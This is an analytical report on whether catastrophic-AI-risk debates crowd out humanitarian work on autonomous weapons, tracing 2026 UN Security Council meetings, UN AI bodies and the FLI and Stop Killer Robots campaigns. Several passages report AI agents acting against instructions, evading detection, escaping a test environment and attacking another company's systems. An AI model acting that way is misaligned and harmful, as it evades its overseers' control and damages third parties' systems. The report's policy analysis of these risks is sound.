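Diplomats at the weapons talks in Geneva hardly mentioned loss of control over advanced AI, but the Security Council in New York took up both that risk and the role of technology in war. On 23 September 2026, a leading AI researcher and the heads of three AI companies briefed the Council on the danger that people could lose control of AI. On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed it on technology and armed conflict.

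The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president chooses the theme of a few prominent meetings. France devoted one of these meetings to AI safety, so it could not use that meeting for autonomous weapons. But AI safety crowded out autonomous weapons only if France would otherwise have chosen them as the theme.

### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

Neither framing dominated the Council's formal meetings on AI before 2026.

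| Meeting | Convener | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | AI's effects in general and the lack of global rules |
| December 2024 | United States | Cyberattacks and surveillance by repressive governments |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Loss of control and autonomous weapons, raised by different speakers |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse |
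| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Technology in armed conflict, including AI |

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the 2023 meeting and called for global governance of "transformative technologies". Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) quotes China's warning that AI should not become a "runaway horse", the remark that came closest to addressing loss of control. The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people.

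Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the United States convened the next formal meeting. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken praised AI's uses in medicine and disaster forecasting, but warned the Council that hackers could use AI to make their attacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments were using it to watch journalists. Most of these harms happen outside armed conflict and fall well short of a catastrophe for society, so they fit neither the humanitarian law framing nor the catastrophic risk framing well.

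Both framings appeared at the South Korean debate in September 2025. Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and sought a binding instrument by 2026, UN News (2025) reported. He also asked for legal reviews of military AI and for human accountability, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the same debate, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, warned of loss of human control, malicious use in bioweapons and cyberattacks, and a concentration of economic, political or military power, according to the official summary, the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

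None of these three meetings was specifically about autonomous weapons, so advocates of a weapons treaty had no regular slot on the Council's calendar for discussions of loss of control to displace.

### September: the companies and the Council

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the choice of theme in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems that summer, and France considered the risk serious enough for the Council. If that account is right, the incidents led to the meeting. Without them, France might have chosen a different AI topic or another subject, such as a war. Nothing in Barrot's explanation suggests that autonomous weapons were its second choice.

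For the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, France had to explain why the subject belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument connects AI to the spread of dangerous weapons, which the Council has dealt with for decades, and does not depend on the law of war.

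Bengio told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the three threats he named: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted states to agree on what counts as an AI incident, share incident reports and promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, adds that Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying "The race is not a law of nature," and called for licensing of the most advanced systems.

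The company heads accepted much of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify the promises of states and companies. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not meet Amodei's condition, because Russia and the United States do not support one. Anyone who starts with what all the great powers will accept is likely to leave out the main humanitarian demand, even if they are not hostile to it.

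Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disagreed with part of the diagnosis. Delangue warned against fear-based stories about AI, including science-fiction imagery, and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. This resembles the complaint in Nature's 2023 editorial, but Delangue wanted more open-source tools and fuller disclosure of what AI agents do, and did not suggest that the Council focus on civilians in war instead. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). People who want to limit access to advanced AI have to answer that objection, whatever their view of autonomous weapons.

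According to Xinhua, none of the four briefers proposed anything on autonomous weapons. Altman reportedly called for "meaningful human control", the weapons campaigners' phrase, but over advanced AI systems as a whole. Xinhua paraphrased the remark, so the wording may be the reporter's. If it was Altman's, it shows that the phrase can be used in discussing catastrophic risk without its legal content, because none of his proposals would require a commander to check a target.

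Some governments brought up weapons anyway. China's ambassador spoke about attacks on civilians, and Liberia's argued that the Council is responsible for any technology that affects how wars are fought. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026), the only source here for Liberia's speech, reports that the ambassador also warned against too much and too little regulation, especially where AI is connected with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

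Journalists mixed catastrophic risk and autonomous weapons more freely than the briefers did. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) began with Amodei's warning of "a risk to humanity as a whole". It then quoted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, on machines deciding what happens on the battlefield, and a professor on the Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians. It also mentioned that Guterres had warned of "killer robots" the day before. People who opened the article because of the threat to humanity therefore also read about autonomous weapons. The first subject drew attention to the second instead of crowding it out, unless the reporters would otherwise have written a separate article about the drone.

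### November: the law of war and much else

Latvia held the Council presidency in November for the first time. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026) lists Latvia's priorities as Ukraine and the challenges and opportunities of new technologies. On 24 November, President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change (Chancery of the President of Latvia, *TIEŠRAIDE*, 2026). The Council was evidently still willing to discuss AI two months after France's meeting.

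Spoljaric's speech had the most purely humanitarian message of the day. According to its full title, no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond "the limits of human control", where "control" means control over how people fight (*ICRC president*, Spoljaric, 2026).

Guterres addressed far more issues, and Bengio or Amodei could have made most of his proposals in September. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks under independent oversight. He also said that the companies that build the systems must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

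Guterres then named three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race that also consumes energy, water and minerals. He said that wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for escaping accountability, and that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He again asked states to start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, three days after the CCW's Review Conference dropped the word "negotiate" from its mandate.

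The four comparison questions show how far the two meetings overlapped:

| | 23 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | France | Latvia |
| Main speakers from outside governments | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | Guterres, Spoljaric |
| What harm did they name? | Loss of control, biological weapons and other catastrophic misuse, concentration of power | Machines deciding whom to kill, nuclear catastrophe, falsehoods, an uncontrolled AI race |
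| Who must answer for it? | Chiefly companies that build advanced AI, under rules that governments set | People who use force, and also the companies |
| When would the rules apply? | During development and testing, and after an incident | At each decision to use force, and also when assessing advanced systems |
| What remedy did they propose? | Common tests, verification, incident reports, licensing | A binding weapons instrument, human control over nuclear weapons, common baselines for advanced AI |

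In November Guterres included much of the catastrophic-risk agenda in a debate about conflict, while the September briefers included almost none of the humanitarian agenda. The choice of speakers explains much of this difference. A Secretary-General speaks for the whole organisation and can hardly leave out a major subject, whereas Altman was invited because of what OpenAI builds. It is fairer to compare the specialists, Altman and Spoljaric, whose framings barely overlapped.

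The breadth of Guterres's speech may also have left less time for targeting. But the speech covered disinformation, minerals and data centres' demand for water as well as standards for advanced AI, so there is no particular reason to think that loss of control, rather than one of the other topics, took time from the law of war.

### What governments said, and when

China allows the most direct comparison between the meetings, because its state news agency, Xinhua, summarised Ambassador Fu Cong's speech at both. In September, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or for deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian facilities. Fu also said that states should avoid arms races and strategic miscalculation, and that humans should always have the final decision. Xinhua's summary of the November speech, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026),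 says that Fu asked states to respect the UN Charter and relevant international law and to keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention civilians or IHL.

Fu therefore used more humanitarian language at the meeting about loss of control, and more general language about controlling AI at the meeting about conflict. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a meeting's theme determined which danger governments talked about. Fu may have had less reason to talk about weapons in November, when the Geneva conference had just ended. Xinhua's editors may also have created the difference when they shortened both speeches.

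Other parts of China's message hardly changed. At both meetings Fu mentioned risks from AI itself as well as from how people use it. Fu also objected both times to exclusive technological blocs, defended developing countries' access to AI, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it. These demands took up more of the summaries than either civilians or loss of control. They seem to have mattered most to China, but sorting its speeches into the two framings would leave them out.

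For the United States, Britain and France, the comparison runs from the Council's earlier work on AI to September 2026, so it can't show whether the November theme changed their emphasis. The American position changed the most. In 2023 and 2024 the United States named harms AI could do, mainly through repression and hacking. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure". The change of president between those dates is a simpler explanation than any contest between the framings.

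Kratsios's speech also shows how counting words can misrepresent a government's position. Borenstein and Peltz note that he was one of the few speakers in the chamber to say "superintelligence". People who fear extinction favour the term, so a word count would have grouped the United States with them. But the US government was the most opposed to global limits, and President Trump had used the term the previous day to praise the technology.

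Britain's position was more consistent. Cleverly had called for global governance in 2023, and in September 2026 Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued for a single set of global standards and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. Miliband was blunter than Cleverly about the danger. He told the Council that the technology companies "are right" to say the world cannot leave it to them to prevent disaster.

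On 31 December 2025, France, Slovenia, Denmark and Greece supported a joint statement on AI and international security that warned of the risks of irresponsible use (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). By September, Barrot was comparing AI with the atom and with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. France had moved towards the catastrophic-risk framing, plausibly because of the summer's incidents, which fell between the two dates and which Barrot gave as the reason for the meeting.

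Russia's deputy ambassador agreed in September that humans must control AI, but thought each state should decide how. Russia held that international dialogue had to rest on consensus and remain between governments. It takes much the same position on autonomous weapons.

The United States and Russia thus resisted international limits on advanced AI in September and weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons in November. They did not need to set one framing against the other, because an objection to binding international rules applies equally to both. As permanent members of the Council, both countries could also veto a resolution on either subject. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States did reach a narrower agreement with China, on AI incidents, around the time of the September meeting. The agreement was some gain for advocates of limits on catastrophic risk,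 but supporters of a weapons treaty got nothing comparable from the same two governments.

Speeches are good evidence of which terms a government will use in public, but poor evidence of its reasons or of what it will accept in a negotiation. At the November debate, India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict (ANI, *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*, 2026). Yet Human Rights Watch blamed India, among other countries, for blocking treaty negotiations in 2021. India may have changed its mind since, or it may equally believe that human oversight is desirable but a treaty is not.

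A researcher would need a baseline even with complete records of both meetings. Suppose ten members mentioned civilians in November, but only four of them had done so in September. From those counts alone, the September theme would seem to have kept six members from mentioning civilians. But if only four of the ten had mentioned civilians at the general AI debate in 2025, the better reading is that the November theme led six more governments to mention them and the September theme had no such effect. Because the Council's membership changes every January, this comparison would work only for governments that served in both years.

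The General Assembly offers a larger sample. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at its high-level debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The amount governments said about AI was clearly not fixed, so they could raise loss of control without dropping autonomous weapons. But leaders' speaking time did not grow with their interest in AI, so a mention of loss of control could still have replaced a sentence about a war.

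### A scientific panel and a dialogue

The Security Council can discuss AI one month and drop it the next. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a more permanent arrangement by creating two bodies through resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report that is meant to inform policy but does not recommend policies. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss AI policy, with the panel's findings as a common starting point. The Dialogue was launched in New York in September 2025 and held its first full meeting in July 2026. Guterres told the Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue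 gives them all a say.

Neither body can bind a state or a company. They matter for the relation between the framings because they give some subjects, including loss of control, a regular place on the UN's calendar and experts whose job is to follow them. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel's brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents described how OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. Diplomats could use a UN document to understand the incident instead of relying on the companies involved.

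### The line between civilian and military AI

Resolution 79/325 limits both the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. Neither therefore covers autonomous weapons, targeting software or AI in nuclear command, which states discuss in disarmament forums.

Different officials take part in those forums. China sent its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, to the informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, where he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and stressed its "responsible" use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Human Rights Watch worries about this vocabulary, but nobody at the Dialogue would have had a mandate to take up the point.

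The separation protects the humanitarian side from competition for meeting time. A session on superintelligence at the Global Dialogue can't take time from autonomous weapons, because the Dialogue was never open to that subject. The weapons talks in Geneva have their own days, and delegates are unlikely to spend them on models escaping from data centres. Any competition has to be over staff or money, in foreign ministries that send the same few people to both forums or in organisations that want to attend everything.

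The arrangement still favours the catastrophic-risk framing in one respect, because a standing panel of independent scientists now covers loss of control. The CCW's expert group, despite its name, consists of government delegations, and supporters of a weapons treaty mostly have to supply technical evidence themselves or rely on the ICRC. If delegates in Geneva wanted an authoritative summary of how often image-recognition systems mistake civilians for soldiers, the panel could summarise research on image recognition in general, but its mandate would not allow it to assess the military use.

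This unequal distribution of expertise may not be evidence of crowding out, because states might have created no panel at all if its mandate had included their armed forces. Governments that object to binding limits on autonomous weapons would have had an obvious motive to keep independent scientists away from their weapons, even if no one had been talking about extinction. The text of the resolution does not show how states reached this compromise.

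The division is hardest to maintain for general-purpose models. The incidents that led to the September meeting involved versions of Claude, the model that US forces reportedly used to help choose targets in Iran. The panel may study how such a model behaves when it escapes a civilian test but may not assess how it ranks targets for an air force, although a tendency to ignore instructions or hide mistakes would matter in both settings. Weapons reviewers can apply the panel's published work to a targeting system, but they can't ask the panel to investigate the question they need answered. The panel's scientists also have less reason to learn how armies use the models they study.

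Secretary-General Guterres pointed to the same problem in November, telling the Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring and that this raised questions about accountability. The mandates of the UN's own AI bodies depend on that distinction.

The Security Council is one place where states can disregard that line. Its responsibility for peace and security covers attacks by escaped software as well as by drones, if its members consider the danger serious enough. Bengio, who chairs a panel with a civilian mandate, could therefore brief it on international security. On 18 November the Council's members also held the first meeting of an informal expert group that deals with technology's effects on peace and security, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a group could bring weapons lawyers and AI safety researchers together. It could also make them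 compete for time on the agenda, which the separation of the other bodies has so far mostly prevented.

### One speaker, both dangers

Officials can combine the framings more easily than institutions can. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, linked existential risk, corporate power and autonomous drones in a September 2026 speech. His office is well placed to do this because human rights law applies in both peace and war, so he did not have to decide whether a danger was civilian or military before discussing it. Corporate power also connects the framings, because the same companies may supply both an advanced general model and the software that an army uses to select targets.

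The speech shows that concern about extinction and concern about drones can fit in one argument. It is weak evidence about whether they compete in practice, since an official can name three dangers in a speech without having to choose among them. Allocating limited staff would be harder. If Türk's office could hire one more investigator, it would have to decide whether that person should examine drone strikes or the companies developing advanced AI.

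Secretary-General Guterres repeatedly raised both catastrophic risk and autonomous weapons. In September 2026 he called runaway AI one of "three existential threats", with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and within days he warned of killer robots. In November he raised both concerns in one speech to the Council, but proposed a different remedy for each. He wanted states to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on standards for advanced AI, and to negotiate a separate instrument on autonomous weapons.

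## What campaigns have done together and against each other

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio and three company heads warned the Security Council about losing control of AI. The same day, ministers and UN officials met elsewhere in New York to call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Six governments sponsored that meeting with the UN human rights office, the ICRC, The Elders (a group of former world leaders) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

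The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has campaigned on autonomous weapons since 2015, partly alongside Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began its public campaign in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations. FLI is nonetheless an unlikely partner for the ICRC. Its *Annual Report 2024* describes its mission as steering technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks", and it also campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. Its roughly 35 full-time staff have to divide their time between the two subjects, so FLI is an obvious place to check whether worry about extinction draws effort away from civilians in war.

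### Eleven years of campaigning on weapons

In July 2015 FLI published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and well suited to assassinations and ethnic killing. They feared killing on a large scale and asked for the same remedy as the humanitarian campaigners, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". They also had a professional motive, because they worried that AI weapons would turn the public against their field.

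Two years later FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students. Stop Killer Robots hosted a screening during the CCW's expert meeting in Geneva in November 2017. The screening is fairly good evidence of an alliance, because the coalition used part of its own programme at the talks to show a film about mass killing.

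People who study war also criticised the film. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that governments had little reason to mass-produce such drones for terrorists, and that defenders could stop them with something as simple as netting. Russell and several people at FLI published a reply. The two sides disagreed about how likely mass killing was, which matters a great deal to the catastrophic-risk framing but much less to a lawyer who wants to know who is responsible for a single death.

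In 2018 FLI shifted from asking governments for a ban to asking its own field to sign a pledge. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. By 2020, 247 organisations had signed. Promising to limit one's own conduct can require more sacrifice than asking others to act, but the many signatories that had never planned to build a weapon gave up nothing.

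The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expanded its military work in 2024, a year after it became widely known for warning about advanced AI. That April it took part in two conferences outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In Freetown, West African governments agreed on a common position in favour of a treaty after discussing the spread of autonomous weapons, their use by armed groups in the Sahel and biased training data. In Vienna, more than 1,000 participants, including representatives of 144 states, attended the first global conference on autonomous weapons organised by a state. FLI valued the Vienna conference because delegates could speak frankly about genocide, weapons that target people and the possible collapse of deterrence, which the CCW's narrower remit discouraged.

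Attending a conference with a thousand other people is weak evidence of an alliance. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put more work into *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), its handbook for officials new to the subject. The guide refers readers to Automated Decision Research, the monitoring service of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, for an up-to-date list of each government's position, so FLI helps get the coalition's data to diplomats.

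The New York forum is even stronger evidence, because FLI and the ICRC both sponsored it two months before the CCW's Review Conference, and many speakers urged states to start negotiations there. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the audience that the report the expert group had just adopted was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". The event's ten sponsors may still want different things from a treaty, and this account of the event comes from FLI, which helped organise it.

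### What FLI hopes to gain from a treaty

FLI has been open about its reasons. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) presented weapons as an early test of whether governments can govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Jones argued that rival states will need to coordinate to avoid a reckless race to AGI, and that autonomous weapons give them a smaller problem to practise on. If they can't prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, Jones wrote, it is nearly impossible to see how they would prevent a race to AGI.

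A second argument, about norms, was that people who accept machines making decisions to kill will find it harder to insist on human responsibility for an algorithm's decisions in a court or a hospital. Jones also considered the weapons dangerous in their own right. Someone who can buy thousands of small drones needs no army to operate them, so a small group could kill on a scale that once required a state. Jones therefore called the weapons a new class of weapon of mass destruction and a "nascent catastrophic risk".

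The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* makes much the same case. It argues that potential adversaries will need experience in coordinating before advanced AI requires it, and that governing autonomous weapons is a way to gain that experience.

This gives FLI a reason to work on weapons that doesn't depend on concern for any particular civilian. Its support could fade if it concluded that governments would learn nothing useful about AGI from a treaty and that drones would never kill on a large scale. But FLI has kept working on weapons through the arrival of ChatGPT, the extinction statement and three years of intense lobbying on advanced AI. It had many chances to drop the subject in those years, which suggests that its interest is not only tactical.

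The poor outcome of the weapons talks in November 2026 is awkward for the precedent argument, which treats them as a test of whether states can govern AGI. They are probably a weaker test than the argument assumes. Armies already own autonomous drones and think they need them, whereas no government owns a superintelligence, and every government could have reason to fear one that nobody controls. The United States reached an agreement with China on AI incidents in the same autumn that it helped weaken the weapons mandate. Weapons may be the harder subject to agree on, and if so, failure there is weak evidence about the chances of an agreement on advanced AI.

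### One treaty, two sets of fears

At the UN consultations in New York in May 2025, members of Stop Killer Robots spoke about digital dehumanisation (reducing people to data that a machine processes), algorithmic bias, human rights violations and gaps in legal accountability, according to the coalition's *Annual Report 2025*. In March 2026, the coalition told the CCW that there can be no meaningful responsibility without meaningful human control.

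The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tends to emphasise large-scale dangers. Its *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that the expense and deaths of war have sometimes pushed governments towards diplomacy, and that cheap, scalable weapons could remove some of that pressure. FLI's guide adds the danger of "flash wars". Autonomous weapons usually learn from classified data, so neither side can test how its machines will react to the other's. An unexpected movement by one machine could set off a response from another, and fighting could escalate before anyone overrode the machines.

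These lists don't separate the two organisations neatly. The first danger in FLI's guide is the accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots now describes its purpose as countering threats to "humanity and human dignity", and after an earlier failure at the CCW its coordinator Richard Moyes spoke in an Amnesty International UK press release of "catastrophic humanitarian consequences". Audience explains some of this, since FLI offered diplomats a legal problem first, while the essay for readers worried about extinction led with precedent and mass destruction. Choosing the argument most likely to persuade a particular audience isn't dishonest, but it makes the wording of any single document poor evidence of its author's motives.

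Their demands are closer than their fears:

| | Future of Life Institute | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers it stresses | Mass killing, accidental escalation, spread to armed groups, unclear responsibility | Dehumanisation, bias, human rights violations, unclear responsibility |
| What a treaty should do | Ban systems that target people or escape meaningful human control; limit the rest in time and space | Ban systems that target people; require meaningful human control over the rest |
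| Where to negotiate | Outside the CCW, since November 2026 | Wherever states will start, as of August 2026 |
| What else it wants in AI policy | A halt to superintelligence | Norms on targeting software, personal data and automated harm |

FLI has moved towards the position of most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2020 Jones called an outright ban the ideal outcome, although the definition of these weapons excluded missile defences and systems under robust human control. By 2024 FLI was recommending the combination of prohibitions and regulations that most treaty supporters had settled on.

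FLI and Stop Killer Robots have different fears but want the same ban, because the weapon FLI fears most, a cheap drone that hunts people, is also the one that Stop Killer Robots considers most degrading. For other weapons, their fears could lead to different rules. Suppose one army installs a single gun that fires automatically at anyone who approaches a border, while another buys 5,000 drones that attack only armoured vehicles. A ban on weapons that target people would outlaw the gun and leave the drones subject to limits on where and how long they operate. A rule written only to prevent large-scale disaster might do the reverse.

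A negotiation could therefore strain the agreement. Two armies' anti-vehicle drones could start a flash war without either side targeting a person. If Russia or the United States offered to accept a ban on anti-personnel systems in return for dropping every limit on scale and duration, Stop Killer Robots would get its main prohibition, but FLI would lose most of the protection it wants against escalation. No government has made such an offer, so nobody knows whether either group would abandon their shared position.

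Manufacturers often promise that better software will spare civilians, and this affects the campaigns' objections differently. Greater accuracy would weaken the objection that biased image recognition kills the wrong people. It would not address the objection about dignity, because a machine would still be choosing whom to kill. It would also make FLI's worst case more likely. FLI warns in its guide that systems which can tell people apart more reliably are also better tools for genocide and targeted killing. A weapon that always hit the intended victim could satisfy a narrow reading of distinction when used by one commander and still be ideal for ethnic murder if a different commander used it.

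Both organisations find IHL too narrow on its own. FLI complains that the CCW's focus on the conduct of war leaves out human rights, ethics and the spread of weapons to armed groups. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots worried that states had become so focused on compliance with existing law that they were playing down the wider importance of human control.

### How they reacted to November 2026

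The Review Conference's decision to "elaborate" an instrument disappointed both groups. Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that the weapons were already "killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". He called the result an empty agreement and blamed the consensus rule. The statement did not mention superintelligence, extinction or a race to AGI.

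The Associated Press reported that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". In remarks that Løvold quoted, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put "civilians and humanity at risk" and counted AI in the targeting cycle among the technologies already on the battlefield. The two organisations' statements are hard to tell apart, though only one of the organisations was founded to prevent extreme risks.

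Other treaty supporters were also unhappy, to varying degrees. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and later founded the advocacy group Lex International, saw the result as two more years of delay. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that some negotiators thought the compromise was better than nothing because it showed that UN disarmament could still function. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty.

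FLI went further in public about next steps than Stop Killer Robots had before the conference. Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". In August, Stop Killer Robots had said that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, that one year would be enough, and that states that still valued international law should go ahead without any that refused.

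Humanitarian campaigners proposed leaving the CCW long before Tegmark did. When the previous Review Conference failed in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using consensus to hold the majority hostage. Amnesty International had called for an external process like those on landmines and cluster munitions. The choice between the General Assembly and a separate process is still undecided, and the two campaigns could disagree about it. Opponents of a treaty can take part in the General Assembly and try to weaken the text, while only willing governments would join a separate process.

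FLI was running another campaign during the Geneva conference. On 18 November, while delegates argued over the mandate, it publicised a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Tegmark still responded to the Geneva result, and reporters quoted him. Press statements can't show whether FLI would otherwise have sent more people to Geneva or found more sympathetic journalists there, so *A\** is missing here.

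### The letter against Bletchley

The best-documented quarrel took place in Britain. On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit a missed opportunity in a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the organisers were Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights.

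The signatories made two separate complaints, about the agenda and the guest list. They described the agenda as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems. They wanted to talk instead about workers dismissed by algorithms, borrowers profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the artists and small businesses that large technology companies were squeezing out. They also wrote that the corporations building the systems would help to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected had been marginalised.

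Seats at a summit are limited, so the second complaint comes closer to describing crowding out than the first. The exclusion was only partial, which is consistent with the letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited". The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the letter and were also on the government's list of participants, as was FLI. But without the fear of catastrophe, there might have been no summit to be excluded from. The case for displacement would be stronger if ministers had replaced a planned conference on algorithms at work with one on extinction, but the letter does not claim that they did.

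Abby Burke of Open Rights Group also argued that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias, and that an agenda of apocalyptic future risks obscured this. On this view, a government can use a distant danger to look responsible while avoiding questions about its own software. The argument is plausible, and it would apply equally to a government that talked about drone strikes abroad.

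The letter was less hostile to work on future risks than its most quotable lines suggest. Its signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They asked for an equal place in the discussions and for the full picture to be considered, but they did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit.

FLI had drawn direct criticism earlier, when it published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper together on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter ignored harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They also objected to the longtermist ideas behind it. Amnesty, which signed the Bletchley letter, has also warned against "speculative discourses" about AI.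 AlgorithmWatch also objected to longtermism in 2025.

All of this is real opposition, and some of it is bitter. Very little of it is about war. The harms that Cantwell-Corn quotes from the Bletchley letter happen at work, in banks and on the street, and Gebru and Bender's complaint concerned FLI's letter on large AI models, not its work on weapons. People who cite these disputes as proof that catastrophic risk crowds out humanitarian law are usually relying on the fact that human rights organisations took part. What those organisations work on matters more:

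| Organisation | What it works on here | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Weapons and the law of war | Sponsored the 2026 New York forum with FLI |
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons, and since 2025 the systems that feed them | Screened FLI's film in 2017 |
| Amnesty International | Weapons and civilian AI | Signed the Bletchley letter; backs a weapons treaty |
| Privacy International | Mainly civilian AI and surveillance | Signed the Bletchley letter; spoke at a Stop Killer Robots event in 2025 |
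| TUC, Connected by Data, Open Rights Group | Civilian AI | Organised the Bletchley letter |

Article 19, which signed the letter, defends free expression. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with Article 36, the weapons campaign group behind the term "meaningful human control".

Amnesty is the most informative case because it has been on both sides. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amnesty joined Human Rights Watch in calling on governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which one of Amnesty's programme directors said were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". FLI wanted the same treaty that week. Amnesty objects to building civilian AI policy around extinction risk, but it shares FLI's main demand on weapons. This is partly because Amnesty complained in 2023 that governments were attending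 to speculation, and autonomous weapons were no longer speculative by 2026.

### Stop Killer Robots widens its scope

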